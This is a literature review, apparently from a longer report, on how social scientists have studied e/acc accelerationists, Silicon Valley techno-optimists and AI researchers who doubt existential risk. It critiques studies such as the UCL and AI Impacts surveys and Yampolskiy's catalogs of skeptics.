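Andreessen's manifesto, published in October 2023, has itself become a subject of study. He argued there that regulation had demoralized human ingenuity and that society's only way forward was to develop technology faster, AI above all. In *Articulating the Future*, a master's thesis at Loyola University Chicago, Yeomans (2026) examines how the manifesto helped create a shared ideology among AI's leaders. Yeomans draws on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who studied how political language unites people with different aims. Yeomans argues that Andreessen turned Silicon Valley's familiar techno-optimism into a radical form of accelerationism, which Yeomans calls "t/opt", and that Altman and Musk both hold it despite disliking each other.

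The proposed explanation here is that the manifesto persuaded people. Yeomans examines what makes it effective, including its appeals to logic, which is more than most critics of accelerationism do. But a popular manifesto may only express what its readers already think. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen was expressing a position already popular among tech executives and Twitter users. Pérez-Urbina's scores don't separate the manifesto's effect from other causes. Altman's writing became much more one-sided during 2024, after the manifesto appeared, but also after a year of rising investment and competition. Musk would be a surprising convert, since he had signed the pause letter seven months before Andreessen published the manifesto. The simplest way to find out whether it changed anyone's mind would be to ask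 people who read it.

*Muskian Futurism* (Ranger and Ranger, 2025) identifies five strands in the ideas surrounding Musk's public persona: futurism, cyber-libertarianism, neo-reaction (an anti-democratic movement with followers in the tech world), white supremacism and Musk's personal self-interest. Like the TESCREAL thesis, it explains a view of the future by the ideas associated with it and the interests of its backers. Ranger and Ranger are more hostile than Gebru and Torres, calling the strands "(pseudo)intellectual" and the whole a "dangerous technocratic accelerationism". It may well be dangerous, but a study of one extremely unusual man can provide little evidence about the thousands of engineers and investors who expect AI to go well.

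Other scholarship mentions e/acc mainly to argue against it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) briefly describes the movement and attributes to it a "blind faith" in technology and markets. A Science article, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), contrasts accelerationism with a more democratic way of developing AI. Writers outside the journals are blunter. The blogger Xenogothic, who writes about an older and more academic accelerationism, says in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that "E/acc is rubbish, of course," and regards it as market optimism under another name. Breland's magazine article *Merchants of Death* traces e/acc to the far-right philosopher Nick Land but grants that its current proponents keep their distance from him.

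None of these writers set out to do sociology, and some of their criticisms may be right. But while a reader who distrusts hostile accounts of AI risk believers can turn to the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, there is no comparable set of interviews with e/acc supporters.

Researchers could study AI accelerationists. *Analyzing Accelerationism as Terroristic Praxis* (Rausch, 2024), a University of Chicago thesis, includes a digital ethnography of Discord groups associated with the alt-right. These are accelerationists of a different kind, who hope to hasten the collapse of society, and they are presumably less open to researchers than people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter names. The nearest thing to a neutral treatment of AI accelerationists' online culture comes from research on another subject. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024)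 traces the religious and cosmic imagery in two long conversations with Claude to the communities that use that imagery. Singler, an anthropologist, had earlier studied fear of AI on LessWrong.

### Older studies of Silicon Valley

Technological optimists look much better studied when one searches under other names. In the 1990s, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a "Californian ideology" that combined free-market politics with a belief in technology as personal liberation. Fred Turner's 2006 history traced similar ideas to the communes of the 1960s, whose members hoped that the right tools could save the world. Turner also spent "a lot of time inside Google", as quoted in *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism* (Nachtwey and Seidl, 2020), and noticed a circular argument there. Starting from the motto "Don't be evil", people at Google reasoned that information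 was good and that Google provided information, so whatever was good for Google was good for everyone. He compared the Burning Man festival in the Nevada desert to the Protestant churches of an earlier capitalism, describing the festival as a place where workers could live out their industry's ideals.

Nachtwey and Seidl argue that tech elites believe they are the world's greatest do-gooders because of "solutionism", the belief that entrepreneurs can fix social problems with technology and make money by doing so. To measure solutionism, they collected 2,326 paragraphs from speeches and interviews by 30 of the richest Americans in newer tech companies, about 1.5 million paragraphs from the technology magazine Wired, and about 161,000 from the Harvard Business Review. Coders sorted 1,518 passages by the kind of justification they contained, such as free competition, efficiency, the public good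 or solving a social problem. A program then estimated how common each kind was in the rest. The coders agreed reasonably well, scoring 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A sole author like Pérez-Urbina cannot easily make this check.

Solutionism was the elites' leading justification, closely followed by the market and efficiency. It had become more common in Wired but was marginal in the Harvard Business Review. The University of Basel's *Improving the world a la Silicon Valley* reports the same pattern, based on the version Nachtwey and Seidl published in 2023.

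They also interviewed Google employees in California and Europe, and concluded that many really believed in the company's mission. They attribute this to the habits of engineers and programmers, the legacy of the counterculture, and the need for a new defense of capitalism after the financial crisis. They think solutionism is probably wrong, but that most of its adherents are sincere. Their best evidence for taking the beliefs seriously is that they sometimes cost the company money. When Google took a Pentagon contract to apply AI to drone targeting, employees who believed in the motto "Don't be evil" protested until Google dropped it. The protests also showed how far the workers' politics differed from their bosses', so a workforce's views shouldn't be inferred from its chief executive's essays.

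In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) examined whether the tech elite shared a belief in meritocracy, a sense of mission and a consistent view of democracy. They approached all 100 of the richest people in technology, as ranked by Forbes, but got only one face-to-face interview. They therefore studied what these people had published: 49,790 tweets from the 30 with verified English-language accounts, the websites of 60 foundations, and 17 letters explaining their writers' promises to give away at least half of their fortunes.

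They found that the elite used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, against 2,267 in an equally large sample from ordinary American users. This is weaker evidence of support for meritocracy than it seems, because their list of merit words includes "value", "plus" and anything beginning with "great". "Great" was one of the elite's favorite words, and a chief executive who tweets about a great new product is not necessarily defending meritocracy. A survey reported in City Journal's *The Disrupters* asked founders about meritocracy directly, so their views did not have to be inferred from word choice. All of them said that a meritocracy inherently leads to an unequal world, and one added that "an uninspired population is a stagnant population". The number of founders was small, about 12 on one of the questions.

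Like Nachtwey and Seidl, Brockmann and colleagues think the elite are mostly sincere, and they reject the charge of hypocrisy. They see a real, often missionary devotion to good causes, but also a failure to notice how great wealth undermines democratic equality. They also mention two earlier studies based on closer contact. In a 2008 book that drew on ethnography, the historian of science Steven Shapin found that people in high-tech enterprise meant it when they said they wanted to make the world better. The other study, a 2019 survey of technology entrepreneurs by David Broockman and two colleagues, is part of a literature that finds such people socially liberal but hostile to regulation and unions.

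A newer line of research studies employees. *Building the Future?* examines how software workers imagine technology, aims to present their own perspective on digital capitalism, and notes a growing literature on tech workers. Hebrew University's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* reports that tech workers are broadly liberal but not uniform, and that those who don't write software resemble other professional elites more than they resemble developers.

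Scholars have done more than read optimists' manifestos when studying Silicon Valley in general, but not when studying AI. The older studies measure faith in technology as a whole, which is a poor guide to what someone thinks about advanced AI. For example, Musk belongs to the elite whose speeches Nachtwey and Seidl coded for solutionism, yet he signed the pause letter. These studies did not examine views on the danger of advanced AI, so they cannot explain why one technologist with this outlook dismisses it while another is deeply worried by it.

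### Whether e/acc is a group

Perhaps nobody has done fieldwork among effective accelerationists because there are too few of them. Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, raised this possibility in 2026 on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet. Grace could think of very few notable members besides the founder, who posts as "Beff Jezos". The three or so she had spoken to each held unusual views of their own. At times the movement seemed to hope that AI would replace us because it is better than us, and at other times to expect AI to be too unimpressive to pose a threat. People in AI safety already accept most of the points its spokesmen made in a recent documentary, such as that AI could cure diseases.

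Grace suspects that e/acc "barely exists" and offers several reasons why it looks bigger than it is. It annoys people in AI safety, so they think about it a lot. It attracts trolls because it makes a good villain. Journalists who want to balance a story about AI safety also need an opponent to quote. One commenter thought the many internet ideologies with "/acc" in their names had about ten posters each.

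*Tech Strikes Back* (Asparouhova, 2024), published in The New Atlantis, gives a more sympathetic account. Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced e/acc in a tweet in May 2022 and has admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. The movement nevertheless won over Andreessen, Garry Tan (who runs the startup investor Y Combinator), and several other founders and investors, some of whom added "e/acc" to their online names. Many supporters did not work on AI. Asparouhova argues that e/acc caught on because the public had turned against the tech industry after 2016, technologists had lost confidence, and the movement encouraged them to start building again. Its founders also said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and objected to letting fear direct that work.

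These accounts are compatible. Grace asks whether there is a group of people who share a doctrine and talk to one another, and she has good grounds to doubt it. Asparouhova describes a mood that spread among people with money and large audiences. Neither estimates how many people are involved. The movement received more attention after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, according to Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt*, but Grace thinks attention is misleading. Incoherence is also weak evidence against a movement, since Grace concedes that AI safety includes both people who want to stop AI and people who want Anthropic to take over the world as fast as possible.

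Both writers lean toward a side. Grace works on AI risk and was puzzled by her opponents. Asparouhova is kinder to the accelerationists than to the people they oppose. She suggests that AI safety appeals to technologists who find comfort in predicting human behavior with mathematics, and that a wish for regulation may be the industry's subconscious way of reassuring itself of its importance. She gives a social explanation of e/acc too, but presents the movement as an understandable response to events, while she explains the technologists' worry by their psychological needs. Observers who favor the optimists can therefore treat the two sides as unevenly as those who favor the believers.

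Grace's most useful suggestion is that the real opposition might be people like an OpenAI employee who has heard a little about AI risk, finds it annoying and has dismissed it as crazy without thinking it through. There could be very many such people. They don't write manifestos, so studies of manifestos will miss them. A scholar who spends years on e/acc may be studying a few dozen colorful people and overlooking several thousand ordinary ones.

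### Jasmine Sun's interviews

Jasmine Sun, the journalist who heard the conference guest complain about "the monkeys", has gone looking for those ordinary employees. She held hour-long private conversations, which she calls "AI ethnographies", with researchers at the leading AI companies, some of them friends and others strangers. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes what they told her. She asked them, among other things, what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who was getting Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to eliminate many jobs within a few years.

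Sun heard several reasons for building the technology anyway. Many researchers believed that eventual benefits, such as cures for all diseases, would justify a painful transition. Many thought that somebody would build superintelligence regardless, and that they could do more good by working at the frontier than by staying out. Some wanted to secure their own families' future before the disruption came. A few didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One influential person told Sun he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year.

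These explanations are better than those in most scholarly work on AI optimists because they include arguments, interests and temperament, and because they came from the people concerned. They also make the label "optimist" harder to apply, since some of these researchers think the technology might kill everyone, and many who expect a wonderful future fear for the next generation of workers.

Sun also describes social pressure of the kind that Ahmed and colleagues looked for among believers. She reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, implying a timid person who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution, while people there admire building something disruptive. Sun worries that this steers impressionable young people away from safety work, although technical safety research seems to suffer less because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed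 its concerns. If she is right, some people in the industry are unworried partly because worrying is embarrassing. No published study has measured this possible social cause of optimism.

Her conversations were off the record, so nobody can check them. The account doesn't give the number of people she spoke to or how she chose them, and acquaintances who agree to talk for an hour about the future of humanity may be more reflective than their colleagues. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the answers, because it advises people on careers that address problems like AI risk. A sociologist could ask the same questions with the same promise of anonymity, and publish how many people were interviewed and how they were selected.

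## Studies of AI researchers who doubt the danger

Unconcerned researchers are much easier to find than effective accelerationists because their papers list their email addresses. Since 2016, survey teams have used those addresses to contact tens of thousands of AI scientists, so we have rough estimates of how many researchers hold which opinions about AI. We know far less about how some researchers came to be unworried, and the fullest lists of their arguments come from people who think they are wrong.

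### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a University College London (UCL) team to learn whether the public debate about AI reflects what AI researchers think. The team collected 165,226 names from AI papers on the preprint site arXiv and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024. People completed 5,318 questionnaires, and the team analyzed the 4,260 that came with clear consent, which is about 4.3% of the number of people invited. The team's stated response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

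These researchers were mostly positive about AI. Only 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

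O'Donovan and colleagues call the last figure "a corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, the team's main coder, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

The figure can't support that answer. A researcher who put the chance of human extinction at 10% could still name misinformation as their biggest worry, because it is already here. The 96.6% who named something else therefore include both people who take extinction seriously and people who find the idea absurd, and the survey didn't measure how many there are of each. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing about AI worried them.

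The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher read a tenth of them and proposed categories, and the team settled on 51 codes, with up to three per answer. Several codes besides "existential risk" cover related fears:

- "Alignment and control" (4.0%) includes an answer about making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests.
- "Advanced AI" (2.0%) covers the development of superintelligent or sentient systems.
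- "Safety" (1.6%) covers unspecified fears, such as that AGI is approaching and we are not ready.
- "Disempowerment" (1.0%) covers the loss of human agency or meaning as machines take over more tasks.

Together with existential risk, these codes add up to 12.0%, but the sum may count some answers more than once. The published table shows only that between 4.0% and 12.0% of answers had at least one of the five codes. O'Donovan and colleagues calculated that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of another group of worries, which were malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The four separate figures add up to 26.8%, so there was little overlap. If the five codes overlap as little, about 11% of answers had at least one of them, roughly as many as mentioned malicious use, the most common worry. That would overstate the fear of catastrophe, since a worry about alignment may concern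 a system that approves loans, but 3.4% probably understates it.

Karanam concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", that more people wrote about control or alignment, and that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The team does not report how often two coders put an answer in the same category.

The survey's best clue to why some researchers are unworried is whether they think AGI is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of those who thought it inevitable and 10% of those who did not. This makes sense, because people who doubt that AGI is coming have less to fear from it and more reason to be annoyed by talk of it. But researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more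 likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and the survey doesn't show why some people who expect AGI fear it while others are impatient for it.

Karanam reports that existential risk came up about equally often in industry and in universities. If money kept people from worrying, we would expect it to come up less often in industry. However, respondents in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, so their financial interests may still affect their views.

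### The AI Impacts survey and its critics

A survey from the previous year seems to show the opposite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace leads, collected the answers in October 2023. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% gave them at least 10%. The median answers to three more direct questions about extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, were 5% or 10%.

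Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher can thus put the chance of extinction at 5% and still think that concerns about AI come largely from misunderstanding.

The survey's closest measure of how many researchers are unconcerned is the 42% who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. This measure is rough, because someone who answers 4% may be quite concerned, and someone who answers 5% may be thinking of a century so distant that it hardly matters.

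The two surveys agree fairly well where their questions are similar. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to rate eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. The same person could therefore have given AI Impacts a 5% chance of extinction and told UCL that fake news was the greatest worry.

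The two teams asked different questions, and each found plenty of concern about the issues that already concerned its members. AI Impacts asked when machines would surpass people and how likely this was to end in disaster. The UCL team asked whether companies need permission to train on people's work, whether models should be open source, whether industry has too much say over research, and whether developers are responsible for what their systems do. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, the work was part of a project called Public Voices in AI, with money from the British government's research funder. O'Donovan and colleagues call existential risks speculative in their introduction, and their paper includes no question about how likely a catastrophe is.

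Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey objected to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questionnaire and declined to take part. Dietterich said that many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume a kind of machine that some researchers don't expect anyone to build. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

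Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism. Such funding is common in this kind of research. Open Philanthropy and a US defense research program both helped pay for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an earlier survey of machine learning researchers. Grace told *Scientific American* that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

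If other skeptics tend to refuse the survey, as Dietterich did, it will make researchers look more worried than they are. Grace answered this and other objections in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team offered payment and sent many reminders. About 15% of the people they contacted responded. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". People who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and concern about the risk is unlikely to have led them to take part.

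Grace found signs that some people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who replied cited consequences they expected from such research. She thinks opinion could account for something like 10% of non-respondents but wouldn't change the results much. A rough calculation supports her. If a tenth of the non-respondents were skeptics who would have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the people who replied, the share of the whole group below 5% would rise from 42% to about 47%. The median would stay at 5% unless considerably more skeptics had refused.

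Grace's method is stronger than UCL's in this respect. She points out that O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate and don't appear to report measuring which kinds of people failed to reply. But Grace acknowledges that researchers' predictions vary with the wording of the question, and that it is unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction. She also cites a study in which a group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower when the questions first mentioned examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. She doubts that this result would hold up widely, but if it did, the 5% would mostly reflect how people handle small probabilities.

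Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. This may be the most useful figure for estimating how many researchers are unconcerned, because it separates those who find the danger plausible from those who don't. However, only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population answered, and the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT.

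All these figures are dated. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In its 2023 survey, fourteen months later, that date was 2047. Attitudes may have changed too. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In October 2023, 35% had told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but answers from 2023 or 2024 can't be assumed to reflect what researchers think now.

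### Optimism and ignorance as explanations

Most surveys record opinions without asking what goes with them. An exception is a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that Bao, Calice and Brossard published in October 2025, which O’Donovan and colleagues summarize. Bao and her coauthors sorted scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits to society, and did the same for the public. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, were "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were "positive", against 4.4% of the public. (The 9.5% they call "skeptical" seem to be skeptical of AI, not of its dangers.)

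Bao and her coauthors then examined whether these outlooks were associated with political ideology, deference to scientific authority and the news people followed. Researchers seldom look for such causes of optimism about AI. But the survey covers AI's effects on society in general, so a scientist who sees high risks may be thinking of discrimination or lost jobs.

Some researchers may also be unworried because they have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew some basic concepts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Two-thirds of the experts were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Many did not know the safety field's vocabulary. For instance, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety.

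Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. People less familiar with AI safety concepts leaned toward the "tool" view. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than ourselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

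Some people may doubt the danger because they know little about it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know their field's terms and worry about its subject. Doubt could also lead to unfamiliarity, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

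Field also ran an experiment that could have supported the idea that skeptics are unworried mainly because nobody has shown them the argument. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, including an excerpt on the dangers of AI by Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the field's leading textbook, and a news article that didn't mention the subject. None of the passages had a clear effect on participants' beliefs. A few paragraphs can't do much to offset years of unfamiliarity, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. Still, if unfamiliarity were the main reason for skeptics' doubt, reading the argument should have had some effect.

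Field also reports that the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning techniques. A skeptic could say that they are afraid because they don't understand how the systems work. Field suggests instead that they care about future superintelligent systems and not about the failures of existing ones. That is reasonable, but it means that ignorance explains the skeptics' views while different interests explain the believers' lack of knowledge. Bloor's symmetry rule is meant to prevent this unequal treatment. Skeptics who haven't read about instrumental convergence may also have other interests.

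Some participants gave written reasons that don't read like simple ignorance. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another argued that language models have no motivations or objectives, and a third objected to drawing conclusions by extending a line on a graph. Many other researchers shared the first doubt. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, published in 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These researchers may be wrong, but they are judging a technology they work on.

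Field's participants were also hard to divide into camps. 43% agreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks.

### Interviews with doubters

Field took some of the survey's statements from interviews about AI risk that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in March 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and recorded the experts' replies, so there is a substantial record of doubters explaining their views in their own words. But the interviews start with the believer's case and invite objections to it, so, like those in *Big Picture AI Safety*, they are better for collecting arguments than for learning what shaped people's views.

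Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews covered whether AI might automate AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors without human help. Twenty researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI could keep improving itself.

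Others, mostly academics, accepted that an explosion was possible but were not very concerned. They had technical reasons for doubting it. Progress might run short of computing power or good data. AI systems might learn to carry out experiments without learning which ideas are worth testing, a skill that human experts take decades to acquire and often lack even then. One researcher thought people were wrong to imagine a sudden event, because AI already contributes to AI research and will gradually contribute more.

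The interviewees also described social influences on these opinions. A professor said that skepticism is part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticize seems uninformed. A participant said that colleagues may see an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot." Scientists at the leading AI companies said that their bosses encouraged such discussions, and that believers tended to leave universities for the companies. More skeptical participants said that companies have to impress investors and have good reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

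This is close to equal treatment, because Field and colleagues report arguments, incentives and social pressure on both sides. Jasmine Sun heard that "doomer" is an embarrassing label in Silicon Valley. Judging by the interviews, in universities it seems embarrassing to take the idea of runaway AI seriously at all, whether a person hopes for it or fears it.

However, the sample includes few people who are entirely unconcerned. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through earlier interviewees' recommendations. Someone who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to be found in these ways or to agree to an hour's interview. Some of the description of academic culture also comes from people in the companies, who may describe it unfavorably.

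The interviews cast doubt on O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that "distance lends enchantment", an idea from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those further away. In 2025 the people closest to the most advanced systems saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics saw obstacles. UCL's own figures don't fit the idea very well either. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in 2023.

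### Yampolskiy's catalogs

The most ambitious attempts to explain the skeptics come from a believer, the University of Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who, according to Field, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts the skeptics into types and their objections into six categories, then recommends ways to reduce skepticism, at least among AI researchers.

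Almost all of Yampolskiy's types of skeptic are defined by error or bias. Some skeptics are not experts, or are experts in the wrong field. Others are professional skeptics who belong to skeptics' organizations. Some haven't read the literature, or have seen only weak versions of the arguments. The rest have a conflict of interest, like the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe, or are biased, for example by excessive optimism. Yampolskiy has no type for researchers who have read the best arguments and found them unconvincing for good reasons. He writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the literature and remain unconvinced.

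Scott and colleagues found the same one-sided pattern in studies of water fluoridation. Yampolskiy refers to a "scientific consensus" on AI risk, but says it exists mainly within the AI safety community, whose members presumably joined because they were worried. When skeptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that this misrepresents the researchers' views and that facts don't depend on votes. The second answer is correct, but it also applies to the safety community's consensus.

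He also assumes the question is settled when he proposes remedies. He recommends education above all, and endorses proposals by the risk researcher Seth Baum for countering misinformation about superintelligence, which include damaging the reputations of those who spread it.

The list of objections is more useful. It includes the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about, that AI can be just a tool, that AI won't try to preserve itself unless someone programs it to, and that a superintelligent system would be benevolent. Yampolskiy names the people who hold many of these views and quotes several, including LeCun. He gives more attention to his opponents' arguments than Gebru and Torres do in their history of TESCREAL. But he dismisses some objections as too weak to describe and usually answers the others in two or three sentences, so a reader who knew the skeptics only from this paper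 would think they had no reply.

Yampolskiy calls skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and accepts that evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker than evidence about existing ones. He also acknowledges that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished. He attributes the same kind of interest to skeptics, but doesn't consider whether his own interest explains his beliefs.

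Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) published a longer catalog, *AI Risk Skepticism*, which classifies objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", with headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". They assume that each argument is mistaken before they examine it. In the introduction, they say they hope to reveal the critics' motivations, but they later admit that they can't in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. They interviewed nobody for this purpose, although they could have asked many of the people they cite by email.

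### Studies inside laboratories

Sociologists and anthropologists have long observed scientists at work, and the same method could show how unconcern about AI risk develops in everyday conversation. A student might learn from a supervisor's jokes which worries are respectable. A lab might never discuss catastrophe because its members have considered it and moved on, because they have a deadline, or because nobody has ever raised it. A questionnaire would record these different kinds of unconcern as the same answer.

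No published field study of a machine learning laboratory appears to examine why the people in it are unworried. The nearest work is about other questions. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) reports interviews with computer scientists who try to make AI systems fair. Like some other studies, it treats researchers' views as developing through their work, and it notes the pressure to divide results into as many papers as possible. That pressure might also leave little time to think about distant dangers, but the interviews were not about those dangers. The study ends by calling for more ethnography inside laboratories. Spencer Kaplan's unfinished fieldwork in the Bay Area may provide some, though it does not currently focus on people who see no problem.

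The dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) draws on interviews with AI scientists about the movement of machine learning research into companies. The interviewees also answered questions about ethics, responsibility and how the field governs itself, but the dissertation leaves out their answers, saying only that they illustrate the various ways in which researchers accept responsibility or pass it on to others. If the transcripts survive, they record how some of these scientists discussed their responsibilities years before the public letters of 2023 put pressure on their colleagues to take sides.

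## How large the gap is, by volume, method and stance

No published review appears to compare how much scholars have studied AI risk believers, industry optimists and unconcerned researchers. Several related reviews either count the papers these people write or sort research by topic, and neither method measures how often scholars have studied the people themselves.

The two largest counts compare AI safety with AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept the 6,442 on either subject. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped the risks and remedies discussed in 3,550 papers. They write that connecting the two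 communities would take anthropological or sociological research, which they call extremely important but did not attempt. Both reviews compare believers' main field with that of the present-harms critics, and neither has a category for optimists or unconcerned researchers.

Reviews of social science don't sort studies by the people they are about. *A Sociological Eye on AI* (Solaroli and Garzonio, 2026) groups recent work on generative AI under the concepts of agency, communication and memory. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Literature in Social Sciences* (Terlemez, 2026) traces concepts and themes in publications from 2015 to 2025.

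The closest thing to a review of studies of people is *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2024). Brown and colleagues searched Google Scholar for qualitative research on what AI researchers and developers think about AI's impacts. They kept 27 of 386 results, and a further search for views from underrepresented countries found only four more. So scholars have interviewed mainstream AI practitioners many times. But Brown and colleagues compare practitioners by country, by working conditions, and by whether they worry about the quality of their tools or about wider social effects, not by whether they fear a catastrophe.

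There is no similar review for believers, perhaps because there is less to review. Navaie's survey of earlier work relevant to research standards in AI safety discusses only one study, by Ahmed and colleagues, in its section on the sociology of the field.

### A tally of 23 studies

A small tally of most of the studies described so far, plus three others, can at least make the comparison explicit. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto each from believers, accelerationists and present-harms critics. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) reports fieldwork in laboratories that teach computers to interpret images. *Opening the Black Box of AI* is based on interviews with software engineers in the northeastern United States who work on AI and music platforms.

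The coding rules are as follows:

- The group is the people whose views or work the study describes, whether or not they all hold the same view.
- Contact is "yes" if the researchers interviewed their subjects or spent time with them, "survey" if they only sent a questionnaire, and "no" if they used only published material. Reading a public forum does not count as contact.
- Stance is "sympathetic" if the authors share their subjects' main concerns or aims, "critical" if they argue that the subjects' views or influence are mistaken or harmful, and "neutral" otherwise. It refers only to the people studied, so an author can be neutral about them and critical of someone else.
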